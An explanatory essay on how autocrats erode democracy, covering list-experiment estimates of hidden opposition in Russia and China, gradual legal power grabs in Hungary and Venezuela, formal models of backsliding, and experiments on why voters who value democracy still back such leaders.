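A list experiment is a survey method that estimates how many people hold a sensitive view without any one person revealing it. Suppose researchers want to measure support for the president, and they randomly divide 2,000 people into two halves. People in one half see the names of three other politicians and say how many they support, but not which ones. The average answer is 1.1. The other half sees the same three names plus the president's, and the average is 1.8. The two halves should be otherwise alike, so the extra 0.7 comes from the president, and about 70% of people support him. If 85% say they support him when asked directly, about 15% seem to be pretending.

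This protection makes the estimate less precise. If answers in each half vary by about one name around the average, the 70% has a margin of error of about 9 points either way, compared with less than 2 for the direct question. The share of pretenders, estimated at 15%, could then be anywhere from 6% to 24%.

Two other errors can distort the estimate. A woman who supports none of the four politicians would have to answer "zero", which exposes her, so she may say "one" and make the president look more popular. This is called a floor effect. Artificial deflation lowers the estimate, because people tend to count less carefully when a list is longer. If the fourth name makes them miss a tenth of a name on average, the president's estimated support falls by 10 points even though nobody has lied. Researchers can check for this by adding a name that nobody has a reason to lie about and comparing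 the list's result with answers to a direct question.

### Putin's popularity and the Chinese government's

Timothy Frye, Scott Gehlbach and colleagues (2017) applied the method to Vladimir Putin in *Is Putin's Popularity Real?* They used two national surveys of about 1,600 Russians each, in January and March 2015, a year after Russia annexed Crimea. Some lists put Putin beside earlier leaders such as Stalin and Brezhnev, and others put him beside current politicians. The estimates were within 10 points of the answers to the direct question. The researchers found little sign of floor effects and some sign that the method slightly understated Putin's support, so his real support may have been even closer to the official polls. They concluded that most of his reported support was genuine.

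When the same team repeated the exercise from 2020 onwards, the lists put Putin's support 9 to 23 points below the direct answers. *Is Putin's Popularity (Still) Real?* (2023) warns against reading this gap as growing fear. Checks with harmless items suggested that the lists were producing artificially low estimates, and the team could not tell how much of the gap was concealment and how much was careless counting. Artificially low estimates don't undermine the 2015 result, because they make a leader look less popular than he is.

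Philipp Chapkovski and Max Schaub (2022), in *Solid Support or Secret Dissent?*, surveyed 3,000 Russians online about the invasion of Ukraine during its first months. They too found that a majority supported it, even when people could hide their answers.

Researchers have found much larger gaps in China. Darrel Robinson and Marcus Tannenberg (2019) ran four list experiments on common measures of support for the regime, and each showed support about 25 percentage points lower than direct questioning did. Erin Baggott Carter, Brett Carter and Stephen Schick (2024), in *Do Chinese Citizens Conceal Opposition to the CCP in Surveys?*, found a gap of at least 20 points in support for the Communist Party. Their list experiments also suggested that fear of repression keeps about 40% of citizens from joining protests against the regime.

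| What people were asked to support | Asked directly | Estimated from lists |
|---|---|---|
| Putin, 2015 | 86–88% | about 80% |
| Russia's war in Ukraine, 2022 | 71% | 61% |
| Chinese Communist Party, published 2024 | over 90% | 50–70% |

Carter and her co-authors regard their estimate of 50–70% support for the party as an upper limit, because some people may be too frightened to answer honestly even with a list. Deflation would instead make the party look less popular than it is. Both effects are plausible, and the figures are not enough to distinguish them.

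Taken at face value, the lists show that some Russians hid their opposition to Putin in 2015 and to the war in 2022, but that a majority supported each. China is the only case in the table where private opposition might approach half the population. It was also much more repressive than Russia in the years compared, which is consistent with Kuran's idea that people hide their views more where honesty is riskier.

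### When people hide support for the autocrat

In a democracy, social pressure can lead people to hide their support for a candidate rather than their opposition. If respectable opinion condemns him, his critics may look more numerous than they are. In Mounk's interview *Timur Kuran on Why We Lie About Our Beliefs*, Kuran names Donald Trump's election in 2016 and the Brexit vote among the surprises that preference falsification helps to explain.

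Leonardo Bursztyn, Georgy Egorov and Stefano Fiorin (2020) tested part of this in *From Extreme to Mainstream*. Shortly before the 2016 election, they asked 458 people in eight safely Republican states whether they would authorize a donation to a strongly anti-immigration organisation. Of those who could expect complete anonymity, 54% agreed, compared with 34% of those told that a researcher might contact them about their choice. In another group, who were first told that Trump was certain to win their state, 47% agreed when anonymous and 46% when somebody might find out. The news had made people less embarrassed about their hostility to immigrants without making them more hostile in private. After Trump won, the gap disappeared even among people who had not been given this information.

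In *Parliamentary Representation and the Normalization of Radical Right Support* (2021), the political scientist Vicente Valentim found a similar effect in elections. He compared the votes people reported in surveys with the official results, which come from secret ballots. Many people who voted for radical-right parties did not admit it. They were more willing to admit it if their party had just cleared the threshold for entering parliament than if it had just missed. Parties just above and just below the threshold have nearly the same support, so winning seats is the likely reason for the difference.

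Candidates like Trump do not necessarily have a large hidden vote, because people who are ashamed of a particular opinion may still be quite willing to name their candidate. Alexander Coppock (2017) ran a list experiment on 5,290 Americans in September 2016 and estimated Trump's support at 29.6%, slightly below the 32.5% who declared it openly. A hidden vote would have made the list estimate higher than the declared figure.

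An election victory, then, mainly changes which opinions people are willing to voice, and a leader can build on that. Kuran's example is Turkey, where a secular state had restricted religious life for decades and many devout people kept their resentment to themselves. Erdoğan brought that resentment into the open and won essentially free elections, and by Kuran's account, Erdoğan's genuine support then grew. His opponents started hiding their views only later, once his government had become repressive enough.

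Even sincere support may rest partly on beliefs about other people. In four surveys, Noah Buckley, Kyle Marquardt and colleagues (2024), in *Endogenous Popularity*, gave randomly chosen Russians different information about how popular Putin was. Those who learned that he was less popular than they might have thought became less supportive. List experiments indicated that they had changed their minds rather than become more willing to admit an old opinion. A leader in this position can lose a real majority quickly, because some of his supporters back him only as long as they think most other people do.

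## How takeover by small legal steps avoids resistance

Free riding, waiting for others and hiding one's views keep people from acting against a threat they already recognize. A leader who changes the law a little at a time also benefits because many potential opponents do not yet agree that there is a threat.

*On Democratic Backsliding* (Bermeo, 2016) calls this method executive aggrandizement. An elected leader legally weakens the checks on his power one by one. A parliament, a constituent assembly or a referendum approves each change, or a freely elected official decrees it, so the leader can present it as what voters asked for.

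The older method was to suspend the constitution outright in a self-coup. Bermeo counted five self-coups in the 1990s, including Alberto Fujimori's in Peru, but only one in a democracy between 2000 and 2013, in Niger. Military coups against democracies had also become rarer than in the 1960s. Soldiers promised early elections after 35% of successful coups before 1990 and 85% afterwards.

Bermeo argues that leaders turned to legal steps because open methods had become less attractive. Foreign donors cut off aid after illegal overthrows, and election observers made crude fraud riskier. One diplomat remarked that "only amateurs steal elections on election-day". Soldiers have since seized power again in several African countries, but a leader who has already won an election has little reason to copy them.

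Legal changes also give opponents little to rally around. Few people will march over district boundaries or the membership of an electoral commission. An attack on the courts or the press is easier to explain, but the first to protest are judges and journalists, who look like special interests defending their jobs. Democracies often change their electoral and media laws, so it is hard to prove that a particular change has a bad purpose. As a result, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), defenders of democracy disagree about whether there is a threat at all.

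### An example with twenty steps

Suppose a leader can do a country 100 points of harm in twenty steps of 5 points each, and that stopping him would itself do 40 points of harm. Suppose also that the country acts as a single person, so no one can free ride, and that resistance is sure to succeed.

If she judges each step alone, she never resists, because no step is worth a fight that costs eight times as much. If she looks ahead, she has to estimate the chance p that he will go on to the end instead of stopping after the first step. Resisting then saves her 5 points for certain and another 95 with probability p, so she should resist if

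5 + 95p > 40, which means p > 35/95, or about 37%.

The burden of resisting also grows as the autocrat advances, because he uses his new powers against the courts, newspapers and organizations that a citizen would need to resist him. Suppose each step he completes adds 2 points to that burden.

| Steps completed | Harm still to come | Cost of resisting | Chance of his going on needed to justify resisting |
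|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 40 | 37% |
| 4 | 80 | 48 | 57% |
| 8 | 60 | 56 | 93% |
| 9 | 55 | 58 | resisting never pays |
| 10 | 50 | 60 | resisting never pays |

After ten steps she may be certain of his intentions, but the remaining steps would do 50 points of harm and resisting would do 60. Certainty is useful only if it comes before he completes the ninth step.

This assumes that past harm is permanent. If removing the leader also undid the first ten steps, she would gain 100 and lose 60, so she should still resist. A leader therefore benefits from changes that will outlast him, such as long terms for the officials he appoints.

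Disagreement about whether an autocrat will keep taking power makes him even harder to stop. Suppose half the country thinks there is a 60% chance that he will, the other half thinks 20%, and neither half can stop him alone. The first half wants to act at once but can't persuade the second. By the time the second half is convinced, resistance may no longer be worthwhile.

### What the formal models assume and predict

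The example leaves out elections and doesn't explain where people's estimates come from. Three models fill these gaps in different ways.

In *Democracy and Its Vulnerabilities*, Luo and Przeworski (2019) model why people who stand to lose from a gradual takeover do not react in time. According to *Theories of Democratic Backsliding* (Grillo, Luo and colleagues, 2024), a review by several of the modellers, citizens in the model value democracy only because it lets them replace a leader when somebody better comes along. In each period the leader can tilt the system further, which raises his chance of staying in office even if voters reject him. Voters see him do this, and they also see whether the current challenger suits them better than he does.

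In Luo and Przeworski's model, democracy can end by two routes, and voters are not deceived in either. In the first, which they call "populism", voters find the leader very appealing and knowingly let him entrench himself because they don't expect to want a replacement. In the second, "polarization", voters like him so little that they would vote for anyone else, so he tilts the system because he can't stay in office otherwise. Democracy is safe in between, when the rival politicians are neither very attractive nor very unattractive.

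*A Wolf in Sheep's Clothing* (Chiopris, Nalepa and Vanberg, 2025) models how a leader can deceive voters about his motives. The leader may be an ideologue, who wants a radical policy and needs an institutional reform to carry it out, or a closet autocrat, who wants the same policy but also wants the power for its own sake. Voters see the reform but not which kind of leader proposed it. They accept reforms up to a certain size, and this limit is higher if they think closet autocrats are rare or if they want a big change in policy themselves. Both kinds of leader may then propose the largest reform that voters will accept, in which case voters cannot tell from the proposal which kind they face.

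Voters learn little from a modest proposal because many honest reformers would make it too. Suppose, for illustration, that a voter sees a 20% chance that the leader is a closet autocrat, and that an autocrat would certainly propose a given change. If 80% of honest reformers would also propose it, seeing the proposal raises her estimate only to 24%. If only 10% of them would, her estimate rises to 71%. In the twenty-step example, she needed an estimate of 37% to resist at the outset, so she would resist after the proposal that few reformers would make but not after the one that most would make.

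The model predicts that a takeover can succeed even when voters firmly oppose authoritarian rule, and that these voters may regret their choice. It also predicts that suspicious voters will turn down reforms they would have liked from an honest leader. Chiopris and colleagues report that a survey experiment in Poland supported the model's implications.

Grillo and Prato, in *Reference Points and Democratic Backsliding*, assume that people judge a leader against what they expected of him. In their model, most citizens and most politicians dislike violations of democratic norms. The leader first decides whether to challenge a norm and then how far to go. Suppose a full attack would lower a voter's satisfaction by 10 points and a partial one by 4. Once he has issued the challenge, she expects to lose 9. If he then settles for the partial attack, she loses 4, which is 5 better than she expected.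 If relief counts as much as the loss itself, she ends up 1 point happier than if he had respected the norm.

The model therefore predicts that a leader's popularity will fall after a challenge and recover after a partial retreat. It also predicts more challenges where voters are unsure what the leader really wants, for instance because his party no longer stands for a clear programme.

In August 2019 the British prime minister, Boris Johnson, had Parliament suspended for five weeks. 30% of the public supported this and 46% opposed it. His net approval fell from −7% in late July to −18% in mid-September. The Supreme Court annulled the suspension, he accepted the ruling, and by the end of October his net approval was +2%. This fits Grillo and Prato's theory, but they chose the case to illustrate it, and the Brexit deal Johnson reached that October may also have raised his approval. In Poland,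 support for the ruling party fell from about 40% to 35% in 2016 during a dispute over a near-total abortion ban, and recovered only to 38% after the party dropped the bill.

Grillo and colleagues also review a model by William Howell and others of the institutions that are supposed to restrain a leader. In their model, a leader whose latest power grab is blocked by a court or legislature still keeps the powers he gained from the last one, so each success becomes the starting point for the next attempt.

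### Hungary from 2010 to 2025

Hungary had been an "exemplar of a successful post-communist parliamentary democracy", according to *The Anatomy of Backsliding* in Political Violence at a Glance. In April 2010 Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, won 53% of the vote and 68% of the seats. A two-thirds majority could amend the constitution, so almost everything Orbán did afterwards was legal in form.

That summer, parliament amended the constitution so that the governing party no longer needed other parties' agreement to nominate Constitutional Court judges. In November, after the court struck down a 98% tax on large severance payments, parliament took away most of the court's power to review taxes and budgets. The opposition and many lawyers objected, but because the tax targeted generous payoffs to officials, anyone who defended the court seemed to be defending the payoffs.

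A media law followed in December 2010, and Fidesz nominees filled all five seats on a new Media Council for nine years. Newspapers printed blank front pages, and around 10,000 people demonstrated in Budapest in January 2011. The European Commission objected, but only to the parts that fell under European law. Once the government had amended a few clauses, the Commission dropped the matter, and the government could claim that Europe had approved the law.

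In April 2011, Hungary's parliament adopted a new constitution by 262 votes to 44. The Socialists and the Greens boycotted the vote, and there was no referendum in which opponents might have campaigned together. Another law lowered the retirement age for judges from 70 to 62, which forced out more than 200 of them. The judges won in Hungary's Constitutional Court and in the European Court of Justice in 2012, but by then others had their posts, and few got them back. Most Hungarians had no personal stake in whether a few hundred judges kept their jobs.

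Hungary's electoral law of December 2011 cut the number of seats in parliament from 386 to 199, redrew the districts and abolished the second round, in which opposition parties used to unite behind one candidate. Green members of parliament chained themselves to the gates of the parliament car park. Tens of thousands of people protested in Budapest on 2 January 2012, the day after the new constitution came into force, but the next election was more than two years away and the opposition parties were rivals. In 2014 Fidesz won two-thirds of the seats with 45% of the vote.

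Later steps took other legal forms. In March 2013 a constitutional amendment reinstated several provisions that the Constitutional Court had rejected and barred the court from reviewing the content of future amendments. In November 2018, owners friendly to the government donated more than 400 media outlets to a single foundation, and a decree exempted the merger from competition law. Journalists' organizations protested, but each transfer was a private gift. In March 2020 parliament let the government rule by decree during the pandemic, with no fixed end date. When the opposition asked for a time limit, Fidesz accused it of siding with the virus. Jelnov and Senkov, in *Democratic backsliding in times of crisis*, model a situation like this, where citizens want strong measures if the crisis calls for them but can't tell whether the leader has other motives.

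In March 2025, Hungary's parliament passed a law that allowed the police to ban the annual Pride march. This time the objection spread, and on 28 June well over 100,000 people marched through Budapest, many more than at any earlier Pride. Unlike a clause about judicial appointments, the ban was easy to understand, and the march gave people a date and place to defy it. Voters removed Orbán the following April.

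Most voters chose other parties in 2014, but Fidesz won 54% of the vote in 2022, when its record was well known, so deception of the majority does not explain all fifteen years. The media Fidesz controlled and the state money it spent helped it win that share, though nobody can say by how much.

### Venezuela from 1999

Hugo Chávez won Venezuela's presidency in December 1998 with 56% of the vote. On the day he took office in February 1999, he decreed a referendum on electing an assembly to write a new constitution. The existing constitution did not provide for such an assembly, but the Supreme Court had ruled in January that a referendum could go ahead. In April, 88% voted yes, with turnout below 40%. His supporters then won more than 90% of the assembly's seats under voting rules that favoured the largest bloc.

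In August the assembly declared an emergency in the judiciary and gave itself the power to dismiss judges. The Supreme Court accepted this by 8 votes to 6. Its president, Cecilia Sosa, resigned, saying that the court had killed itself to avoid being murdered. The new constitution abolished the court anyway four months later. Few Venezuelans wanted to defend the judges or the old parties, because many thought the judges were corrupt and blamed the parties for years of economic decline. Chávez's supporters could also dismiss warnings in the press as the work of the opposition.

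The new constitution passed in December 1999 with 72% of the vote. It lengthened the presidential term from five years to six, allowed immediate re-election and abolished the Senate.

The opposition then tried twice to force Chávez out early. In April 2002 a group of officers and businessmen overthrew him and dissolved the legislature and the Supreme Court, but he was back in office within two days. A strike in the oil industry that winter also failed, and the government dismissed some 18,000 oil workers. For years afterwards, Chávez could describe his critics as coup plotters, which was true of some of them.

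In May 2004, a law enlarged Venezuela's new Supreme Court from 20 judges to 32 and let a simple majority of the legislature appoint them. Human Rights Watch and opposition legislators objected, but the opposition was putting most of its effort into an August referendum on whether to recall Chávez, which he won with 59% of the vote. The opposition boycotted the 2005 legislative election, so his allies won every seat.

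In May 2007 Chávez's government declined to renew the licence of RCTV, the most popular critical television channel. Legally, this was only the end of a contract, and the channel's support for the 2002 coup made the decision easier to justify. Students still marched against it. In December Chávez held a referendum on 69 constitutional changes, including an end to limits on his re-election, and narrowly lost. Fourteen months later he proposed only to abolish term limits, this time for governors and mayors as well, and won with 55%. Other things had changed in between, but the two votes suggest that he did better with one change than with a large package that gave many different people something to oppose.

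Chávez died in 2013 and Nicolás Maduro succeeded him. In December 2015 the opposition won two-thirds of the legislature. Bermeo, writing that month, took this as a sign that voters could still reverse such a slide. But the outgoing legislature quickly appointed 13 Supreme Court judges, and the court began blocking the new legislature. In March 2017 the court took over the legislature's powers. By then hardly anyone could doubt where the government was heading, and huge crowds protested for months. The court soon withdrew part of its ruling, but more than 100 people died and Maduro stayed in power. One of his main defences was the 2004 law on judges, which had attracted little attention at the time.

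Turkey's early steps weakened institutions that were not very democratic, whereas the Hungarian court that Orbán weakened had a good record of protecting rights. A 2010 referendum let Turkey's president name 14 of the 17 Constitutional Court judges, but it also reduced the privileges of an army that had repeatedly overthrown governments. Bermeo notes that even critics saw "a democratizing edge" in such changes. A Turkish liberal could therefore support them in good faith.

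In *The Anatomy of Democratic Backsliding*, Stephan Haggard and Robert Kaufman found that gradual abuses also divided and disoriented the opposition in sixteen countries. They emphasized polarization and the leader's control of the legislature as well. Both Orbán and Chávez had that control, so one can't credit the small steps alone for their success.

### Whether disguise is what matters

In both countries, some people publicly warned of the danger early. The takeovers succeeded anyway, which suggests that others did not believe the warnings or did not think them important enough. Experiments can distinguish between some of the possible reasons.

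Yeung (2025), in *Dynamic Democratic Backsliding*, tested whether starting with mild steps helps a leader. In January 2024 he asked 4,234 Americans to imagine a governor who shared their party and their policy views. They read about six of the governor's actions, spaced three months apart, and after each one said whether they would vote to remove the governor in a recall election. One group read about six undemocratic steps, ordered from mildest to most severe. The mildest was barring election officials from accepting money from non-profit organizations, and the most severe was proposing to abolish the bipartisan election commission. A second group read about the same steps in reverse order, and a third read about them in mixed order. A fourth group read about six actions that were controversial but not undemocratic, such as vetoing a bill.

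When the worst step came first, 52% voted to remove the leader at once. When the mildest came first, only 30% did, rising to 46% after the second step. In any given round, people who saw the worst steps first were 32% more likely to turn against him than those who saw the mildest first. The mixed order protected him about as well as the gradual one, so he did not need to escalate steadily, as long as he did not start with the worst step.

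By the end, the order of the steps made no difference. Only 18–19% of people in each of the three undemocratic groups had never voted to remove the governor, compared with 40% in the fourth group. Starting with mild steps therefore delayed the reaction but did not prevent it. The delay did no harm in the experiment, because people could remove the governor as easily after the sixth step as after the first, but under Orbán or Chávez, each delay made the next attempt to remove them harder.

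Yeung's result is encouraging, but less so than the 18–19% figure implies. Since 60% of the fourth group also voted at some point to remove a governor who had done nothing undemocratic, attacks on democracy account for only about 21 percentage points of the removal rate. Voting to remove an imaginary governor is also easier than voting for a real opponent.

A leader can also try to disguise a step by describing it as a defence of democracy. Bor and Mazepus (2026), in *Subverting democracy in the name of democracy*, doubt that this works. In the first days of November 2024, they showed 3,008 Americans an invented news article about a law that let a state's Secretary of State appoint special election commissioners and order new elections. They randomly varied which party had passed the law and whether its spokesperson claimed a mandate from the majority, accused the other party of planning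 fraud, or declined to comment. Every version quoted an opponent and an independent organization that condemned the law.

On a scale of support from 0 to 1, the appeal to the majority added 0.004 and the appeal to the other party's fraud added 0.01, neither detectably different from zero. People were 0.10 more supportive when their own party had passed the law. Only 59% could identify the justification afterwards, so many had not read closely. Among those who had, the justifications added 0.05 and 0.06, but these figures are less reliable because the comparison was no longer fully random.

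Bor and Mazepus therefore made a second group, of about 2,000 Poles, pay more attention by having anyone who failed a question about the article read it again. The invented law in this article gave the government more control over public television. The appeal to the majority still had no clear effect (0.02), while the claim that the other party threatened democracy added 0.04. Both worked somewhat better on supporters of the party that had passed the law, adding 0.06 and 0.08. Having people's favourite party in charge, instead of their least favourite, added 0.20.

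Bor and Mazepus cite experiments in Britain and Spain that found a larger effect. People in those experiments endorsed reforms that weakened courts or strengthened the executive when they heard that the majority wanted them. The results may differ because Bor and Mazepus quoted critics in every version of their own study. A leader who controls most of the media can keep many voters from hearing such critics.

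Even when voters hear the critics, they may not believe them. The University of Chicago's *When oversight is contested, citizens are less likely to hold incumbents accountable* describes a model in which citizens depend on a watchdog, such as a newspaper or a court, that may be hostile to the leader. A fair watchdog criticizes only when it has good evidence, and a hostile one criticizes whenever it can, so most criticism may come from hostile watchdogs. A warning is then better evidence of the watchdog's motives than of the leader's conduct. Anyone who already thought the old judges were protecting themselves may have discounted Sosa's resignation for this reason.

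The American experiment also didn't test the effect of one kind of disguise, an innocent-sounding label. The researchers asked everyone about a "bill passed to prevent fraud in elections", so even people who had read no justification saw that stated purpose before they answered. The results are good evidence that a spokesperson's speech adds little to such a label, but they don't show how much the label itself affects people's views, or how much it matters that a legislature had lawfully passed the bill.

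## Why voters who value democracy back leaders who erode it

In Bor and Mazepus's experiments, people's support for a law depended much more on which party had passed it than on how a spokesperson justified it. This suggests a rival to every explanation based on coordination, because there is no united majority to coordinate if half the country understands what a leader is doing and still prefers him to the alternative.

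In *Polarization versus Democracy* (2019), the political scientist Milan Svolik asked why voters who say they are committed to democracy support leaders who subvert it. He rejected the explanations that voters don't have time to notice and that they don't care about democracy. Turkish voters had time to notice, since Erdoğan had governed for more than a decade, with the opposition and the press criticizing him loudly, before Freedom House rated Turkey "Not Free" in 2018. Venezuelans still said they valued democracy while Chávez was dismantling the checks on his power. Throughout the 2000s, 70 to 90% of them agreed with statements supporting it, such as that democracy is the best system despite its problems.

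Svolik argues that elections can force voters to choose between democracy and other things they want. A Venezuelan who wanted more redistribution, for example, had to choose between Chávez and opponents who promised to be more democratic but whose economic policies she disliked.

### How a voter weighs democracy against policy

Graham and Svolik (2020), in *Democracy in America?*, expressed this choice as a formula. Suppose that policy runs along a line from left to right, that a voter's favourite position is x and that a candidate stands at c. Her payoff from that candidate is

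−α × (x − c)² − δ × M.

Here α is the weight she puts on policy and δ the weight she puts on democracy. M is 1 if the candidate has taken an undemocratic position and 0 otherwise. She votes for whichever candidate gives her the higher payoff. Her choice doesn't depend on what she expects other voters to do, so learning that millions of them are angry would not change it.

For example, let the line run from 0 to 10, with α at 1, δ at 4 and the two candidates at 4 and 6. If both respect democracy, everyone to the right of 5 votes for the candidate at 6. If he then proposes to ignore court rulings, the voters between 5 and 6 desert him. Now move the candidates apart, to 2 and 8. The same proposal costs the right-wing candidate only the voters between 5 and about 5.3. In general, the voters who switch occupy a stretch of the line whose length is

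δ / (2 × α × the distance between the candidates).

The number of people in that stretch depends on how polarized the voters are. The table compares two electorates of 100 people. In the centrist one, 22 people stand between 5 and 6. In the polarized one, most people are near the ends of the line and only 3 stand between 5 and 6.

| Voters who desert the undemocratic candidate | Candidates at 4 and 6 | Candidates at 2 and 8 |
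|---|---|---|
| Centrist electorate | 22 | 7 |
| Polarized electorate | 3 | 1 |

A leader who would otherwise win by 55 votes to 45 could afford to lose three supporters to his opponent, but not seven.

Everyone in this example cares equally about democracy. With the candidates at 2 and 8, a voter at 5.2 loses 2.4 points on policy by switching to the candidate at 2 but avoids a loss of 4 points on democracy, so she switches. A voter at 9 would lose 48 points on policy to avoid the same loss, so she stays. The policy loss from switching is even greater when people's views on different issues line up. For someone far to the right on both taxes and immigration, the two reasons for staying add up, whereas for someone with mixed views they partly cancel out.

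### How Americans chose between invented candidates

Graham and Svolik tested the model with a candidate-choice experiment. In August and September 2018, 1,691 Americans in a nationally representative survey each made 16 choices, each between two invented candidates for a state legislature whose traits varied at random. They saw each candidate's party, two of his policies, some personal details and one further action or statement. Some of these actions and statements were harmless, such as having served on the committee that sets the legislature's schedule. Others violated a democratic principle, such as calling for the prosecution of journalists or telling the governor to ignore rulings by judges the other party had appointed. In a survey one to three weeks earlier, the vast majority of the same people had correctly rated these violations as undemocratic.

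An undemocratic position reduced a candidate's share of the vote by 11.7 points, from 50% to 38.3%. Candidates lost the most for wanting to prosecute journalists (16.1 points) and the least for wanting to ban protests (10.2 points). Voters punished candidates more for extramarital affairs or underpaying taxes than for any of the undemocratic positions.

Party loyalty strongly affected whether people punished undemocratic candidates. When candidates from different parties competed, 63.1% of people chose their own party's candidate if both respected democracy, and 54.8% still did if he took an undemocratic position. He therefore lost only about 13% of his supporters. A candidate's strong partisans were less than half as likely to punish him for such a position as were people who leaned towards the other party. Primary elections are thus a weaker safeguard than they might seem, because many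 states bar the people who would punish a candidate most from voting in his party's primary.

Even the most centrist voters would back a more democratic candidate only if his policies were at most 10–15% further from the ones they preferred. A statistical model of all the choices gave a higher estimate of how much voters value democracy. By that estimate, a typical voter would accept a shift of about half the scale on a single economic or social policy to avoid an undemocratic candidate, but would not cross party lines to do so.

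Graham and Svolik assigned traits at random, so some of their candidates were unlike any real ones, such as Republicans well to the left of their Democratic opponents. When they kept only contests between a Democrat and a Republican whose policies differed in the usual direction, the loss fell from 11.7 points to 3.5. Losing 3.5% of the vote to an opponent shrinks a candidate's lead by about 7 points. Only 5.1% of US House districts in 2016 and 15.2% in 2018 had margins that small. In most districts, the majority party's candidate could have taken one of these positions openly and still won.

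### An assault on the eve of an election

Graham and Svolik also found a real election that resembled an experiment. In May 2017, Montana held a special election for its only seat in the House. The evening before, the Republican candidate, Greg Gianforte, assaulted Ben Jacobs, a reporter for *The Guardian*. The state's three major newspapers withdrew their endorsements the next morning, but most voters had already sent in their ballots. Gianforte won 50.2% to 44.1%.

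Five counties counted postal and election-day ballots separately in both 2016 and 2017. Graham and Svolik used 87 precincts in these counties to compare how support for the Republican House candidate changed among postal voters and among election-day voters. The assault seems to have reduced Gianforte's support among election-day voters by 3.6 points. He lost the most support in politically mixed precincts and little or none in strongly Republican ones. About 73% of voters cast postal ballots. If they had also known about the assault and reacted as strongly, he would still have won, with about 50.6% of the votes cast for the two main candidates.

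This evidence comes from real votes, but it is less clear what those voters were punishing. Hitting a reporter shows both contempt for the press and a bad temper, and some voters may have objected only to the temper.

### The rerun in Istanbul

The 2019 election for mayor of Istanbul is a clearer case. On 31 March, the opposition candidate, Ekrem İmamoğlu, beat the candidate of Erdoğan's party, the AKP, by 13,729 votes out of nearly 8.9 million. The AKP alleged irregularities, and the electoral commission voted seven to four to annul the result. The most serious irregularity was that people who were not civil servants had chaired the committees at 754 of the city's 31,186 ballot boxes. The same committees had also counted the votes for district mayors and councils, where the AKP had done better, but the commission let those results stand. İmamoğlu won the rerun on 23 June by 806,014 votes.

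Svolik (2023), in *Voting Against Autocracy*, distinguished three ways voters can punish a party. In vote switching, they move from the party to its opponent. In backlash, people who would otherwise have stayed at home vote against it. In disengagement, its own supporters stay at home. He expected different people to respond in each way. Those who see little difference between the parties often don't vote, so an outrage may bring them out. Weak supporters may switch, somewhat firmer ones may only abstain, and the firmest vote for the party anyway.

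He combined surveys of 6,247 Istanbul residents with the results at each ballot box to estimate how many people did each. A voter who switches sides changes the margin by two votes, because one side loses a vote and the other gains it.

| Type of punishment | Moved against the AKP | Moved the opposite way | Addition to İmamoğlu's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vote switching | 298,000 | 88,000 | 420,000 |
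| Backlash | 399,000 | 38,000 | 361,000 |
| Disengagement | 220,000 | 210,000 | 10,000 |

Some 88% of the electorate made the same choice in June as in March, counting not voting as a choice. About one in eight of the AKP's March voters left it, though the party made up for many of them with people who had not voted the first time. These small shifts produced a landslide against the party only because the city had been almost evenly split.

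Turkey's 2018 currency crisis might also have hurt the AKP that spring, and the near-tie in March may have convinced some people that their vote counted. Svolik calculated that an economic cause would have had to match a 4.6-point rise in unemployment within three months, which had not happened in 17 years of AKP government. He accepts that none of his checks is conclusive by itself, but together they make the annulment by far the most likely cause. The annulment was also a single, obvious breach, unlike the small legal steps leaders usually take to erode democracy.

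The voters who decided the rerun had not always defended democracy. In a candidate-choice experiment that Svolik ran in Turkey just afterward, undemocratic AKP candidates lost the most support among people without a college education. Most college-educated Turks didn't support the party to begin with, so it had few of their votes to lose. Whether a rising autocrat is stopped may therefore depend on people who have tolerated him for years but might still change their minds.

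### Whether voters agree on what is undemocratic

In Svolik's model, everyone recognizes an undemocratic act and gives it the same weight. Researchers questioned this assumption in Poland in the summer of 2021, while the Law and Justice party was bringing the courts and public media under its control. They asked 1,979 Poles to choose between invented candidates for parliament. Some candidates wanted judges whom several parties could agree on, while others wanted the government or the ruling party's leader to choose them. Candidates also differed on whether public television should report independently or defend the government.

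The researchers also measured what each person thought was essential to democracy. People with the most liberal understanding, which stresses civil rights and limits on the government, chose consistently liberal candidates about 25 percentage points more often than people with the least liberal understanding. They were also more willing to abandon an illiberal candidate from their own party. Party preference explained less than 4% of the differences in how people understood democracy, so these views were not just a product of party loyalty. Those with a less liberal understanding mostly paid less attention to candidates' views on democracy (a smaller δ in the formula) rather than seeking out authoritarians.

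Svolik himself has found that δ varies. In *Milan Svolik Asks*, a March 2026 interview on the podcast The Democracy Paradox, he describes experiments in seven European countries, from Sweden to Serbia. Supporters of far-right parties were less willing than others to put democracy before policy. They cared no more about their policies than the left did about its own, so the difference seemed to lie in how much they valued democracy. This pattern may not hold everywhere. In Venezuela in 2016, most left-wing voters rejected an invented right-wing candidate who would make the electoral commission independent and chose another invented candidate who would keep it biased.

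Other voters may value democracy highly but fail to see that their own side is violating it. In *Rationalizing Democracy*, Krishnarajan (2023) showed about 3,300 Americans descriptions of invented politicians who either broke democratic rules or behaved normally, in support of either left-wing or right-wing policies. Right-wing respondents rated undemocratic behaviour for a right-wing cause as at least as democratic as normal behaviour for a left-wing one. Left-wing respondents showed an equally strong bias in the other direction.

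Krishnarajan found that people avoided the conflict in two ways when they explained their ratings in their own words. Some ignored the broken rule and judged only the policy, while others redefined democracy as whatever is good for the country. He repeated the main part of the experiment with more than 28,000 people in 22 democracies and found the bias in all kinds of political settings. It was more common in countries that had recently become less democratic than in old, stable democracies.

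Svolik thinks that most voters know what they are accepting. Before his experiments, he asks people to rate practices from "around the world", and most of them rate the undemocratic ones correctly. But those examples don't involve the respondent's own party, so she has no reason to excuse them. Someone may know that prosecuting journalists is undemocratic and still persuade herself that this particular prosecution is different. Her ratings don't show that she has the rule in mind when she votes. Krishnarajan's explanation also accounts more naturally for the double standard in the American experiment, where Graham and Svolik estimated that voters were about half as harsh on their own party. They had to add a separate term to their model to account for it.

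### Fear that the other side will strike first

Voters may also knowingly support a violation of democratic norms as self-defence. Braley, Lenz and Adjodah (2023), in *Why voters who value democracy participate in democratic backsliding*, surveyed 1,973 American partisans. The more willing respondents believed the other party's supporters were to subvert democratic norms, the more willing they were to do so themselves.

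That correlation could arise because people who want to break the rules accuse their opponents to justify it. To test this, Braley and colleagues ran two experiments, with 2,543 and 1,848 people, in which they told partisans that their opponents were more committed to democratic norms than the partisans had thought. Those who learned this became more committed to the norms themselves and less willing to vote for candidates who broke them. Fear of opponents therefore causes at least part of people's willingness to abandon the norms.

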